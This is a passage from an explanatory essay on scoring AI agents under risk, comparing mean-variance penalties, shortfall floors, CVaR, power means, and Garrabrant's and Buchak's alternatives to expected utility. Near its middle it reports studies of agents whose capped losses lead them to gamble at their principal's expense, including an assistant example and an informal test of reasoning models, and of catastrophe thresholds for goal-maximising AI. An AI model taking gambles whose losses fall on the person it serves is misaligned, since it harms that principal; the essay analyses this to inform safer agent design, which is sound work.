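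A fitness of μ − λσ² with a fixed λ doesn't match even this function, because it lacks the μ² term. As a result it violates the independence axiom. With λ = 0.05, an agent that scores 2 or 22 with equal probability has a mean of 12, a variance of 100 and a fitness of 7, the same as C. If a coin toss decides between this agent and C, the mean is 9.5, but the variance is 56.25, which is more than the average of 0 and 100 because the two means also differ. The fitness of the mixture is about 6.7, so tossing a coin between two equally good agents is worse than choosing either. (The same feature can lead people to change their plans over time.)

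Levy and Sarnat suggested discarding dominated options before comparing means and variances. This would eliminate C, as it should, because L dominates it. But the rule shares a fault with minimax regret, which is that adding an agent that loses can change which agent wins. Suppose agent K scores 8, 8, 8 and 0, which gives it a fitness of 5.4 when λ = 0.05. K loses to C when they are the only candidates. If L is added, C is eliminated and K wins because it beats L.

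### When mean and variance are enough

Markowitz's own defence is that the rule approximates expected utility. In Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, he calls it a common mistake to think that the method requires quadratic utility or normally distributed returns (the bell curve). Either condition is sufficient, but all the method needs in practice is that a careful choice based on mean and variance comes close to the highest expected utility. For a smooth utility function U, the approximation is

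E[U(s)] ≈ U(μ) + ½U″(μ)σ²

U″ measures how the curve bends, and is negative for someone who dislikes risk. The formula is accurate when scores stay close enough to the mean for a parabola to fit the curve there.

Levy and Markowitz tested this approximation in 1979. For logarithmic utility and the annual returns of 149 investment companies, its correlation with the true expected utility was 0.997. For 97 individual stocks, whose returns vary more, the correlation was 0.880 with annual returns and 0.995 with monthly returns. For annual returns on portfolios of five or six stocks, it was 0.998. According to Markowitz, the approximation may do poorly for portfolios that rely heavily on borrowed money.

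This evidence supports the method for diversified investments, whose value seldom changes by a large factor in a year. It has little relevance to agents such as A, whose best score is 64 times its worst. The penalty in the approximation also usually depends on the mean, so the approximation doesn't justify applying the same λ to every agent.

### Counting only shortfalls

An obvious repair is to count only the scores that are too low. Semivariance is the average squared shortfall below a benchmark b, with scores above b counting as zero:

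semivariance = E[ min(s − b, 0)² ]

Markowitz favoured semivariance, calling it "more plausible than variance as a measure of risk" in his Nobel lecture. According to IESE Business School's *Complex strategy unmasked*, he said fewer people use it because of cost, convenience and familiarity. Semivariance is inconvenient when investments are combined. The variance of any portfolio can be calculated from one fixed table of variances and covariances. Markowitz found a similar table for semivariance, but *Downside risk portfolios* shows that its entries depend on the portfolio itself.

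Estrada (2003), in *Mean-Semivariance Behavior*, tested semivariance on returns from 50 national stock markets. He measured it from each market's own mean and doubled it so that it would equal the variance when returns are symmetric. With logarithmic utility, the correlation with expected utility was 0.989 for semivariance and 0.996 for variance. With the most cautious utility function he tried, semivariance had the higher correlation, 0.825 against 0.759.

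L's fitness depends on the benchmark used to measure shortfalls. If the benchmark is each agent's own mean, L's three scores of 7 fall far below its mean of 21.25, while C's scores, also 7, have no shortfall. L's semivariance is then about 152. Doubling it, as Estrada does, gives L a fitness of about 6.0 when λ = 0.05, so L still ranks below C. A fixed benchmark solves this problem, because no agent can then rank lower when one of its scores rises. With a benchmark of 10, the semivariance is 9 for C and 6.75 for L. However, the designer must choose the benchmark, which makes this a penalty tied to a floor.

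*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* offers another repair, which keeps the agent's own mean as the benchmark but doesn't square the shortfalls. When the scores are already utilities, it subtracts at most the average shortfall from the mean. Subtracting the whole average shortfall is the same as capping each score at the agent's expected score and then averaging. Raising a score can never lower the result, since it also raises the cap. L gets about 10.6, safely above C. The method isn't very cautious, though, because even with the full penalty A gets about 10.56 and B gets 10.5, so A still ranks ahead of B.

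### Exponential utility

A designer can also keep expected utility and choose a utility function that gives a similar penalty. Exponential utility is

U(s) = −e^(−κs)

where a larger κ means more caution. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed score that would be as good as the agent's uncertain one:

CE = −(1/κ) log E[ e^(−κs) ]

Expanding the logarithm gives

CE = μ − κσ²/2 + κ²m₃/6 − …

where m₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. Mean minus variance therefore appears as the first two terms, with λ = κ/2. As Johnstone and Lindley note, ranking by mean minus κσ²/2 is exactly right for exponential utility when the payoffs are normally distributed. It is also close when κ is small. With κ = 0.01, the first two terms give L about 18.2, and the true certainty equivalent is about 18.5.

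With κ = 0.1 (λ = 0.05), the certainty equivalents are about 10.8 for B, 9.9 for L, 8.1 for A and 7 for C. L now ranks above C, as it must, because exponential utility always rises with the score. Leaving out the m₃ term had made L look worse than C. That term alone adds about 29 points for L, because L's large deviation from its mean is upward.

First place in the original table still moves from A to B to C as caution increases. A ranks first when κ is below about 0.036, B up to about 0.40, and C above that. When κ is very large, the certainty equivalent approaches the lowest score, so the rule approaches maximin. Adding a constant to every score raises every certainty equivalent by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is.

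The main drawback is that utility levels off quickly. Markowitz describes an investor with steep exponential utility who would rather have a certain return of 10 percent than a 50-50 chance of no return or a blank check. In general, a 50-50 chance of 0 or a prize of any size is worth less than a certain score of (log 2)/κ. With κ = 0.1 that limit is about 6.9, so C ranks above an agent that scores 0 half the time and a billion the other half. Designers who find that absurd can choose a smaller κ or a different utility function.

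### Approximating the geometric average

For logarithmic utility, the penalty depends on the mean. Near μ, the logarithm of a score is approximately

log s ≈ log μ + (s − μ)/μ − (s − μ)²/(2μ²)

If we average both sides, the middle term disappears, because scores are on average no distance above or below their mean. The average of the last term contains the variance. Since the average logarithm is the logarithm of the geometric average G,

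log G ≈ log μ − σ²/(2μ²)

For a small penalty, undoing the logarithm gives

G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

Ranking by the geometric average is thus roughly the same as penalising variance, with a λ of 1/(2μ) that shrinks as the expected score grows. In the coin game with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the approximation gives 1.05 − 0.2025/2.1 ≈ 0.954, close to the true geometric average of 0.949. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* reports very good results for portfolios based on historical returns, where the two methods often led to virtually identical portfolios. Biologists use the same approximation for variance in the number of offspring.

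The table is a harder test:

| | Approximation | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6.2 | 8 |
| Agent B | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Agent C | 7 | 7 |

The approximation works well for B but ranks A below C, the reverse of their true order. It also estimates L's geometric average as about 6.9, just below its estimate for C, although the true value is about 12.2. The error can be much larger when an agent sometimes scores 0. If an agent scores 0 once in a million runs and 100 otherwise, the approximation gives almost 100, but its true geometric average is 0.

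## Setting a minimum acceptable score

A minimum acceptable score is a fixed benchmark for measuring shortfalls. Unlike a penalty for variance, it never counts a high score against an agent. The designer has to decide where to set the minimum and how much it matters when an agent scores below it.

### Counting failures

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule he called safety first, under which an investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of ending below a disaster level. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) gives a version in which the expected final wealth must also reach the disaster level.

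With a floor of 7, A fails in two environments, B in one and C in none, so C ranks first. A higher floor can favor a riskier agent. With a floor of 8, C fails everywhere and B ranks first. With a floor of 20, A and B each fail in three environments, but only A has an expected score above the floor, so A ranks first.

Safety first suits people who gain nothing from exceeding the floor. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies it to someone with a fixed schedule of investments and withdrawals. The disaster level is zero, and only whether the money lasts until the schedule ends matters.

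Most designers also care about scores above the floor. They can set a limit on the probability of failure and choose the agent with the highest expected score among those within it. With a floor of 7, they would choose C if the limit is zero, B if it is 25 percent and A if it is 50 percent. With a floor of 4 and a limit of zero, B and C both qualify, and they would choose B because its expected score is higher.

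A stricter approach is to compare probabilities of failure first and use expected scores only to break ties. This also selects B with a floor of 4 and C with a floor of 7. In general, no single number can represent such a ranking, because no gain in expected score makes up for even the smallest increase in the probability of failure.

### Putting a price on failure

Safety first, without the extra condition on expected wealth, is a form of expected utility that assigns 1 to every score at or above the floor and 0 to every score below it. A fixed limit on the probability of failure is a constraint. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, notes that no utility function can reproduce the ranking this constraint produces, because it contradicts the continuity and independence axioms.

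Suppose the floor is 7 and the limit is 25 percent. B qualifies and A doesn't, so the designer prefers B. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the designer gets the chosen agent or C. The mixture of A and C fails 25 percent of the time, so it qualifies, and its expected score is 14.125. The mixture of B and C has an expected score of 11. The designer therefore prefers the mixture with A, which violates independence.

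Arzac cites a proof by Markowitz about people who accept the axioms and care only about the expected result and the probability of failure. They must rank options by

fitness = expected score − c × probability of falling below the floor

where c is a fixed price for failure. This is the expected value of a transformed score, in which every score below the floor loses c points. With a floor of 7, A ranks first when c is below 25, B when c is between 25 and 32, and C when c is higher. A proposal that Levy and Levy made in 2009, to rank options by a weighted average of expected utility and the probability of reaching the floor, works in much the same way.

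A designer who sets a limit of 25 percent and gets B is therefore choosing as if each failure carried a penalty of between 25 and 32 points, even if they never considered a penalty. Sometimes no penalty would lead to the same choice. If B scored 28 in environment 4 instead of 32, its expected score would be 14, and it would still win under the limit of 25 percent. But A would beat it at any penalty below 29, and C would beat it at any penalty above 28. Choosing between A and C by coin toss would fail as often as B and have a higher expected score.

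Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility shouldn't set a limit in advance on the chance of falling below the floor. They should find the best choice under every limit, discard those that aren't optimal at any fixed trade-off between expected value and that chance, and then decide among the rest. If the results are normally distributed and at least one investment has an expected value above the floor, the investor discards nothing, but the candidates are the same ones mean-variance analysis would give.

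### How far below the floor

A rule that only counts failures doesn't measure how far each score falls below the minimum. With a minimum of 7, B fails once whether it scores 4 or −1,000 in environment 1. An agent that scores 6.9 in two environments ranks below one that scores 0 in a single environment, if both meet the minimum everywhere else.

*Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* describes how later theorists, including Bawa in 1975 and Fishburn in 1977, replaced the count with measures that depend on the distance below a target. The simplest is the average shortfall. For a floor b, a designer can use

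fitness = μ − λ × E[ max(b − s, 0) ]

where μ is the expected score, s is the score in one environment and λ is the price of each point of shortfall. This is again the expected value of a transformed score. Each point lost below the floor costs 1 + λ instead of 1. With a floor of 7, A ranks first when λ is below about 4.2, B when it is between about 4.2 and 10.7, and C when it is higher.

Conditional value at risk also takes account of how low the scores go, but it doesn't need a floor. It is the average score over a stated worst fraction of cases:

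| | Chance of scoring below 7 | Average shortfall below 7 | Average of worst half | Average of worst three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 2.25 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Agent B | 25% | 0.75 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Agent C | 0% | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging over the worst quarter of cases gives each agent's lowest score, so the rule is the same as maximin. Averaging over all cases gives the expected score. Between these, C ranks first when the average covers up to about the worst 56 percent of cases, B from there to about 80 percent, and A above that. If B's score in environment 1 fell from 4 to −1,000, its average over the worst half would fall from 6 to −496, but its number of failures wouldn't change.

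Which cases count as the worst depends on the agent, so conditional value at risk is neither a constraint nor the expected value of a fixed transformed score. It equals the lowest expected score an opponent could produce by changing the weights of the cases within limits. For the worst half, the opponent may at most double each weight. The rule is therefore a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and like theirs it violates independence. For example, C beats B by 7 to 6 over the worst half, but if a coin toss gives a score of 0 on heads and the chosen agent's score on tails, the worst half consists entirely of zeros and the two agents tie.

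As with maximin, very high scores outside the chosen fraction have no effect on the ranking. A designer who cares about high scores as well as low ones can use a weighted sum of the expected score and the conditional value at risk.

### Tiny risks and desperate gambles

A floor with absolute priority can produce strange rankings. Suppose an agent scores a million in every run except one in a trillion, when it scores 6.9. With a floor of 7, C ranks above it. The geometric average treats scores of zero the same way. Raising the limit on failures from zero to 1 percent doesn't solve the problem, since an agent that fails in 1.01 percent of runs is then unacceptable however well it does in the rest. Absolute priority also makes the expected score almost irrelevant in practice. The expected score only breaks ties between agents with the same chance of failing, and because every real agent has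 some chance of failing, two agents almost never tie exactly.

A limit on the failure rate has an advantage over a penalty when the possible gains are enormous. With a penalty of 100 points per failure, an agent that fails half the time can still rank first if its other scores are high enough. A limit of 1 percent rules that agent out, even if someone claims that it has a tiny chance of an astronomical score. A limit is also easier to state, because developers can require an AI agent to succeed in a given share of runs without saying how many points to deduct for a failure.

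The opposite problem arises when an agent is already below the floor. Suppose the floor is 7, and an agent can either take a certain 4 or gamble on a 10 percent chance of 7 and a 90 percent chance of 0. Under safety first it should gamble, because the 4 always fails and the gamble fails only 90 percent of the time. With a fixed penalty for failure, it should gamble if the penalty is above 33 points. With a penalty for the size of the shortfall, it should never gamble, because the gamble has a lower expected score and a larger average shortfall.

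Markowitz considered this appetite for risk a limitation of the fixed penalty. Arzac replied that people trying to reach a minimum standard of living may be better off taking a risk than staying put, and he cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. Arzac is right when all results below the floor are about equally bad. A climber who will freeze unless she reaches a hut has good reason to risk a dangerous slope. But a fund manager who has missed a target does not have good reason to bet the clients' remaining money, because the clients would much rather have 4 than 0.

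### When a low score ends the run

Sometimes a low score prevents any further scores, as when a company goes bankrupt or a robot destroys itself. The environment then sets the floor, and the agent's expected lifetime total already accounts for the points it would lose by crossing it. Suppose one agent earns 10 points in each period it survives and has a 1 percent chance of ruin per period, while another earns 7 points and has a 0.5 percent chance. If they run until they are ruined, their expected totals are 990 and 1,393, so the safer agent scores higher without an added penalty for ruin.

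*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) observes that earlier safety-first theories assume that people prioritize survival. It argues that irreversible failure itself requires evaluating a process's continuation separately from its performance. The example above doesn't require this separation, but it depends on knowing how long the agent would otherwise run and what it would earn.

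The possibility of ruin can also make an agent reckless. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the run ends. The agent can't lose more than it has, so the value of an action is

value = expected reward, with losses capped at the budget + expected future value if the agent survives

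The cap encourages risk because the agent doesn't bear the worst losses, but the agent also has a reason to be cautious, since ruin would forfeit the future value. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to play safe when many rounds remain and gamble when few remain.

One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is a person's accumulated satisfaction. A very dissatisfied person subtracts 100 points, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, a neutral one adds 1 and a satisfied one adds 10. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always gets a neutral reaction. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the person 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies them 95 percent of the time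 and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied. If one round remains and the budget is 10, the expected rewards are:

| | Full loss | Loss capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the principal, the person it acts for, who bears the full loss. A larger penalty for the worst reaction wouldn't change the assistant's choice, because its loss is capped at 10. The principal could raise the reward for a neutral reaction above 9, and the assistant would then ask for more detail. Without that option, a higher reward for satisfaction would make matters worse, because the extreme answer satisfies people more often.

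Jarne Ornia and colleagues also describe a three-round game that starts with a budget of $1. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If the player chooses gold first and then plays as well as possible, their expected final wealth is about $6.88, compared with $6.50 after choosing silver first. But if a principal has to pay the debts, the strategy that starts with gold leaves the principal with an expected $1.25, while choosing silver every time leaves $4.

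In an informal test, three reasoning models from early 2025 chose gold in this game when the prompt let them reason as much as they needed. When told to reason as little as possible, they chose silver, as did two models without special training in reasoning. All five chose silver when the game lasted ten rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't offer this as statistical evidence. Choosing gold also isn't evidence of disobedience, because it was the correct answer to a prompt that told the models to maximise expected returns and said only that play would stop if the money ran out.

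A designer who wants agents to avoid ruin should check who bears any losses beyond the point of ruin. If the principal bears them, the score has to include them, and the designer should choose between agents by the principal's score. Training an agent only on the rewards it receives before the run ends would favour the gambles that the principal wants to prevent.

### Where the floor should lie

In finance, the minimum acceptable score may be the amount needed to repay a debt. A designer of a powerful AI system has no such obvious figure, but could compare the system's performance with what would happen without it, and with what would happen if its goals had nothing to do with what people want.

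Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set a threshold between two such reference values and call performance below it catastrophic. The higher value, contemporary value, is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower value, primordial value, is the best expected result from an extremely capable agent pursuing a goal chosen with no such information. That agent might rearrange the world in ways that destroy nearly everything people value.

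Their main theorem concerns agents that perfectly maximise a goal that only approximates the designer's. Such an agent can stay above the threshold only if the goal contains enough information about the designer's preferences:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the average probability, across environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this average highest. D is larger when the threshold is further above primordial value. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one that does so with probability equal to primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. It needs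 this much information because a particular safe outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the goal has to identify safe outcomes for a great many situations.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who wants one city to keep its electricity probably wants the same for the next city. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, but the groups must still be independent. They expect the requirement to remain enormous in realistic cases, but this is a conjecture about how much a system can infer from what people tell it.

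There is also a difficulty with the lower reference value. To work it out, one must know what a supremely capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, and that depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues call a definition of this kind problematic and replace both values. Baseline value is the expected result if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected result of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

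V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

For example, a Minecraft player might have spent years building a city and be about to deploy an AI helper. Baseline value is the value of the city and its continued growth without the helper. Orthogonal value is the value left after a very simple course of events, which might fill every block of the world at random or leave them all empty. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly below baseline, which is harmful but far from catastrophic. A malicious agent could do worse than orthogonal value by building whatever the player hates most. Marklund and colleagues don't use this worst case as a reference because they are concerned with agents that cause harm while pursuing something else.

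In Marklund and colleagues' most basic numerical example, a point moves around a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. The threshold is about 7.0 if η is 0.1 and 3.9 if η is 0.5, so the designer still has to choose how much loss to call a catastrophe. What counts as "simplest" also depends on the programming language, as do the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results.

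Both definitions apply to expected performance, which makes them less strict than they appear. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of doubling the baseline value of 7.8 and a 20 percent chance of reducing it to 0. Its expected result is about 12.5, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though one run in five ends at 0. A designer who wants to prevent that can use the same reference values but apply the threshold to each run, and limit the probability that a run falls below it.

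If C's score of 7 is the result of deploying no agent, and 0 is the orthogonal value, then a floor of 7 requires an agent never to leave things worse than it found them. A floor of 4 lets it destroy up to three sevenths of the existing value. Describing floors this way makes them easier to discuss than bare numbers, but it doesn't settle which floor is right.

### Agents that meet a target

An agent that maximises its score subject to a floor may still take extreme actions to get the last few points, and those actions may be harmful if the score is slightly wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under a mild condition, some imperfect goal produces better results than contemporary value if the agent pursues it only weakly. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that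 doesn't maximise at all. The user gives it a set of acceptable results, and it must make its expected result fall within that set.

The results can have several parts. For example, a user might accept any mixture of apples and oranges that adds up to ten pieces and costs no more than ten euros in total. The user doesn't have to specify how many apples are worth one euro, and the agent gets no credit for bringing home a hundred pieces.

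The agent first works out which expected totals are achievable from each state. It then chooses an action and adjusts its target to the state it reaches. Suppose the target is 7 points, and an action leads with equal probability to state A, where any expected total from 0 to 20 is achievable, or state B, where the range is 0 to 8. Before the agent acts, the achievable range is the average of these two, 0 to 14, and 7 is its midpoint. The agent then aims for the midpoint of the range in the state it reaches, which is 10 in A and 4 in B. These average 7, so the expected total is still on target. By repeating this step, the agent can meet any achievable target.

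With several measures, the achievable totals form a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues approximate it with a simpler one whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. With two measures, the simpler shape is a triangle. The number of preparatory calculations grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The guarantee requires an accurate model of a finite, fully observable environment in which no state recurs. Few real environments meet all these conditions, although including the time in each state's description satisfies the last one.

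The guarantee also covers only the average. A heating system with a target of 20 degrees could meet it by setting the temperature to 0 or 40 degrees on a coin toss. In the table, B meets a target of 15 points exactly, but so does an agent that behaves as A about 56 percent of the time and as C otherwise. Dima and colleagues use further criteria to choose between the many policies that meet a target, and discuss several meant to favour conservative behaviour. The target alone can't serve as a complete fitness function because it only separates agents that meet it from those that don't. Ranking the successful agents by expected score would bring back the maximising that the target was supposed to prevent, so a designer would need to rank them by something else, such as how little they change their surroundings.

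## What is lost when everything is reduced to an expected value

Reducing an agent to an expected value can mean either averaging its raw scores or first converting each score to a utility, such as its logarithm, and averaging the utilities.

Averaging raw scores discards everything about them except their mean. Agent A's expected score is 21.25, the same as for an agent that scores 21.25 in every environment or one that scores 85 in environment 4 and 0 in the other three. The means also don't show that A's lead over B comes entirely from environment 4. Averaging utilities loses less, because the designer can choose a utility curve on which a drop in score reduces utility more than an equal rise increases it.

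### Transform, average, transform back

To get the geometric average, we can take the logarithm of each score, average the results and then reverse the logarithm. The same procedure works with any steadily rising or falling function f:

M = f⁻¹( p₁f(s₁) + p₂f(s₂) + p₃f(s₃) + … )

M is a certainty equivalent, like the one for exponential utility. The power means are the best-known family of such averages. They use f(s) = s^r:

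M = (p₁s₁^r + p₂s₂^r + p₃s₃^r + …)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the expected score. As r approaches 0 it approaches the geometric average, and as r becomes more and more negative it approaches the lowest score.

| Power r | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected score) | 21.25 | 15 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 7 |
| 0 (geometric average) | 8 | 11.3 | 7 |
| −1 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 7 |
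| −2 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 7 |

A ranks first when r is above about 0.41, B when r is between about −1.95 and 0.41, and C when r is below about −1.95. The powers 1/2, 0 and −1 match the utility functions of Tom, Dick and Harriet, the three investors in Samuelson's example.

Transforming back doesn't change the ranking, so ranking by a power mean is the same as ranking by the expected value of s^r if r is positive, of log s if r is 0, and of −s^r if r is negative. Each of these functions rises with the score, so every power mean of positive scores ranks agents by an expected utility and satisfies all four axioms. A designer who uses the geometric average is still ranking agents by an expected value, on a scale where doubling a score always adds the same amount.

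In an expected utility, a score's contribution still can't depend on the agent's other scores. A 7 in environment 1 adds a quarter of the utility of 7, whether the agent scores 7 or 64 in the other environments.

### Measures that no transformation reproduces

If a measure breaks even one of the four axioms, no choice of utility function can reproduce all its rankings. Most of the rivals to the expected score break independence:

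| Measure | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Maximin, with luck averaged within each environment | Independence |
| Maximin over every possible run | Independence and continuity |
| Mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance | Independence |
| Conditional value at risk | Independence |
| Minimax regret against a fixed benchmark | Independence |
| Minimax regret, comparing two agents at a time | Transitivity |
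| Garrabrant's geometric average of expectations | Independence |

Maximin breaks independence. Suppose agent G scores 10 and 4 in two environments, and agent H scores 5 in both. Maximin prefers H because its minimum is higher. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the designer gets the chosen agent or agent J, which scores 0 and 10. Averaged over the coin toss, the mixture of G and J scores 5 and 7, and the mixture of H and J scores 2.5 and 7.5, so maximin now prefers the mixture with G. If the designer instead counts heads and tails as separate environments, both mixtures have a minimum of 0 and maximin is indifferent between them, which also breaks independence.

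Maximin also violates continuity. It ranks a certain 7 above any gamble between 8 and 1, even one with a 99.9999 percent chance of 8, so no probability makes the two equally good. For a fixed list of agents with different minimums, a power mean with a sufficiently negative power gives the same order as maximin. A power of −2 is enough for A, B and C, but no single power works for every list.

In the same example, mixing with J reverses the minimax regret ranking of G and H if the designer measures regret against a fixed benchmark of 10 in both environments. The largest regrets are 6 for G and 5 for H, but 5 for the mixture of G and J and 7.5 for the mixture of H and J. Comparing only two agents at a time avoids this problem, because mixing both with a third agent shrinks every difference between them in the same proportion. But pairwise regret produces cycles, such as the one among P, Q and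 R. If regret depends on the whole list of candidates, adding a losing candidate can change the order of the others, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't allow.

A variance penalty and conditional value at risk also violate independence, as earlier examples showed. Conditional value at risk can reverse a preference. C beats B over the worst half of cases, but if a coin toss gives a score of 100 on heads and the chosen agent's score on tails, the worst half consists of all the tails cases, and B beats C by 15 to 7.

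### A geometric average of expectations

The geometric average of positive scores satisfies independence, but Garrabrant rejects the axiom because he takes the geometric average at a different point. For each of several utility functions, he calculates an ordinary expected utility. He then takes the geometric average of the results:

V(gamble) = E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂ × E[U₃]^w₃ × …

The utility functions may belong to different people or represent one person's different aims, and the weights w add up to one. If one function has all the weight, this is expected utility.

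In Garrabrant's example, a married couple must choose where to spend the rest of their lives. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston. He may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either. Suppose their utilities are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her utility | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| His utility | 10 | 20 | 100 |

With equal weights and no job in California, Boston has a geometric average of 28.3 and Atlanta 24.5, so the couple prefer Boston. Suppose instead that he has an 80 percent chance of getting the job. If they plan to move to Atlanta when he doesn't get it, she expects 44 and he expects 82, for a geometric average of about 60.1. If they plan on Boston, she expects 40 and he expects 84, for an average of about 58.0. Atlanta is now their second choice after California, because the chance of California already gives him so much that the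 fairer choice in the remaining cases is the city she prefers.

A critic could wait until the husband fails to get the job, then offer to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse because they still take into account the possibility in which they went to California, just as a homeowner doesn't ask for the insurance premium back when the house hasn't burned down. This is a good defence for a couple who made an agreement in advance, but Garrabrant extends it to a couple who never discussed the question and simply do what they would have agreed to. The husband then has a better reason to complain, because he gives up something real in return for a possibility that didn't happen and that he never bargained over.

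A geometric average of people's expected utilities can also favour a coin toss between two options over either option, which an expected utility cannot do. If one option gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 10, each option has a geometric average of about 3.2. A coin toss between the options gives each person an expected utility of 5.5, so its geometric average is 5.5.

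An economy may behave in a similar way. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* gives the example of someone who cares a great deal about an event and spends money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, this person is left with less money and influence, so what the economy does then depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. The essay treats this only as a possible example of a stable alternative to expected utility, because its author knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves, armies and corruption.

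### Caring about the whole gamble

According to expected utility theory, anyone who would rather have $50 than a fair coin toss for $100 must value the first $50 more than the second. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, thinks people can have another reason for this preference. One person might need exactly $50 for a bus ticket and have little use for more. Another might value the second $50 as much as the first, but prefer a guarantee to the risk of getting nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them a utility curve that flattens as the amount of money grows, although only the first person values additional money less.

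If the curve explains all caution, refusing a small bet can imply refusing much more favorable large ones, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they are. If their utility function is concave, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by more than 9 percent with every $210 of added wealth. These falls compound so quickly that the person must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all. Similar results follow even if the person refuses small bets only up to a certain level of wealth. Someone who refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 must, with $340,000, refuse one between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670.

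A defender of expected utility can reply that refusing the small bets is the mistake. With logarithmic utility, for example, a person accepts the bet on $100 and $110 once they have more than $1,100. Buchak's other example, which Maurice Allais published in 1953, doesn't depend on assumptions about the curve:

| | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
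| Gamble 2 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Gamble 3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Gamble 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and one prize is much larger. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because it guarantees a million. But to turn the first pair into the second, we only need to replace an 89 percent chance of $0 with an 89 percent chance of $1 million in both gambles. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

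0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m)

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both preferences.

Buchak's own rule starts with the lowest utility an agent might get and adds each possible improvement in turn, weighted by a function of its probability:

value = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The utilities run from lowest to highest, and each P is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight a chance of improvement gets. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 is worth $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. With the same risk function and utility equal to the square root of the money in millions, the four gambles have values of about 0.022, 0.012, 0.992 and 1, which fits the usual preferences.

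If the scores in the table are utilities and r(p) = p², A gets

1 + 0.5625 × 3 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.0625 × 48 ≈ 8.7

B gets 9.25 and C gets 7, so B ranks first. Maximin and conditional value at risk over the worst half of cases are both special cases of this formula. For maximin, r is 0 for every probability below 1. For conditional value at risk, r is 0 up to one half and then rises in a straight line to 1. Unlike a variance penalty, the formula never ranks an agent lower because one of its scores rises.

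For Buchak, the risk function describes how a person pursues what they want, and in particular whether they prioritise guaranteeing something fairly good or keeping a chance of something very good. She regards it as neither a belief nor a desire, and thinks two people with the same beliefs and desires can reasonably have different risk functions. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that people who maximise expected utility are rational, and denies only that everyone must do so.

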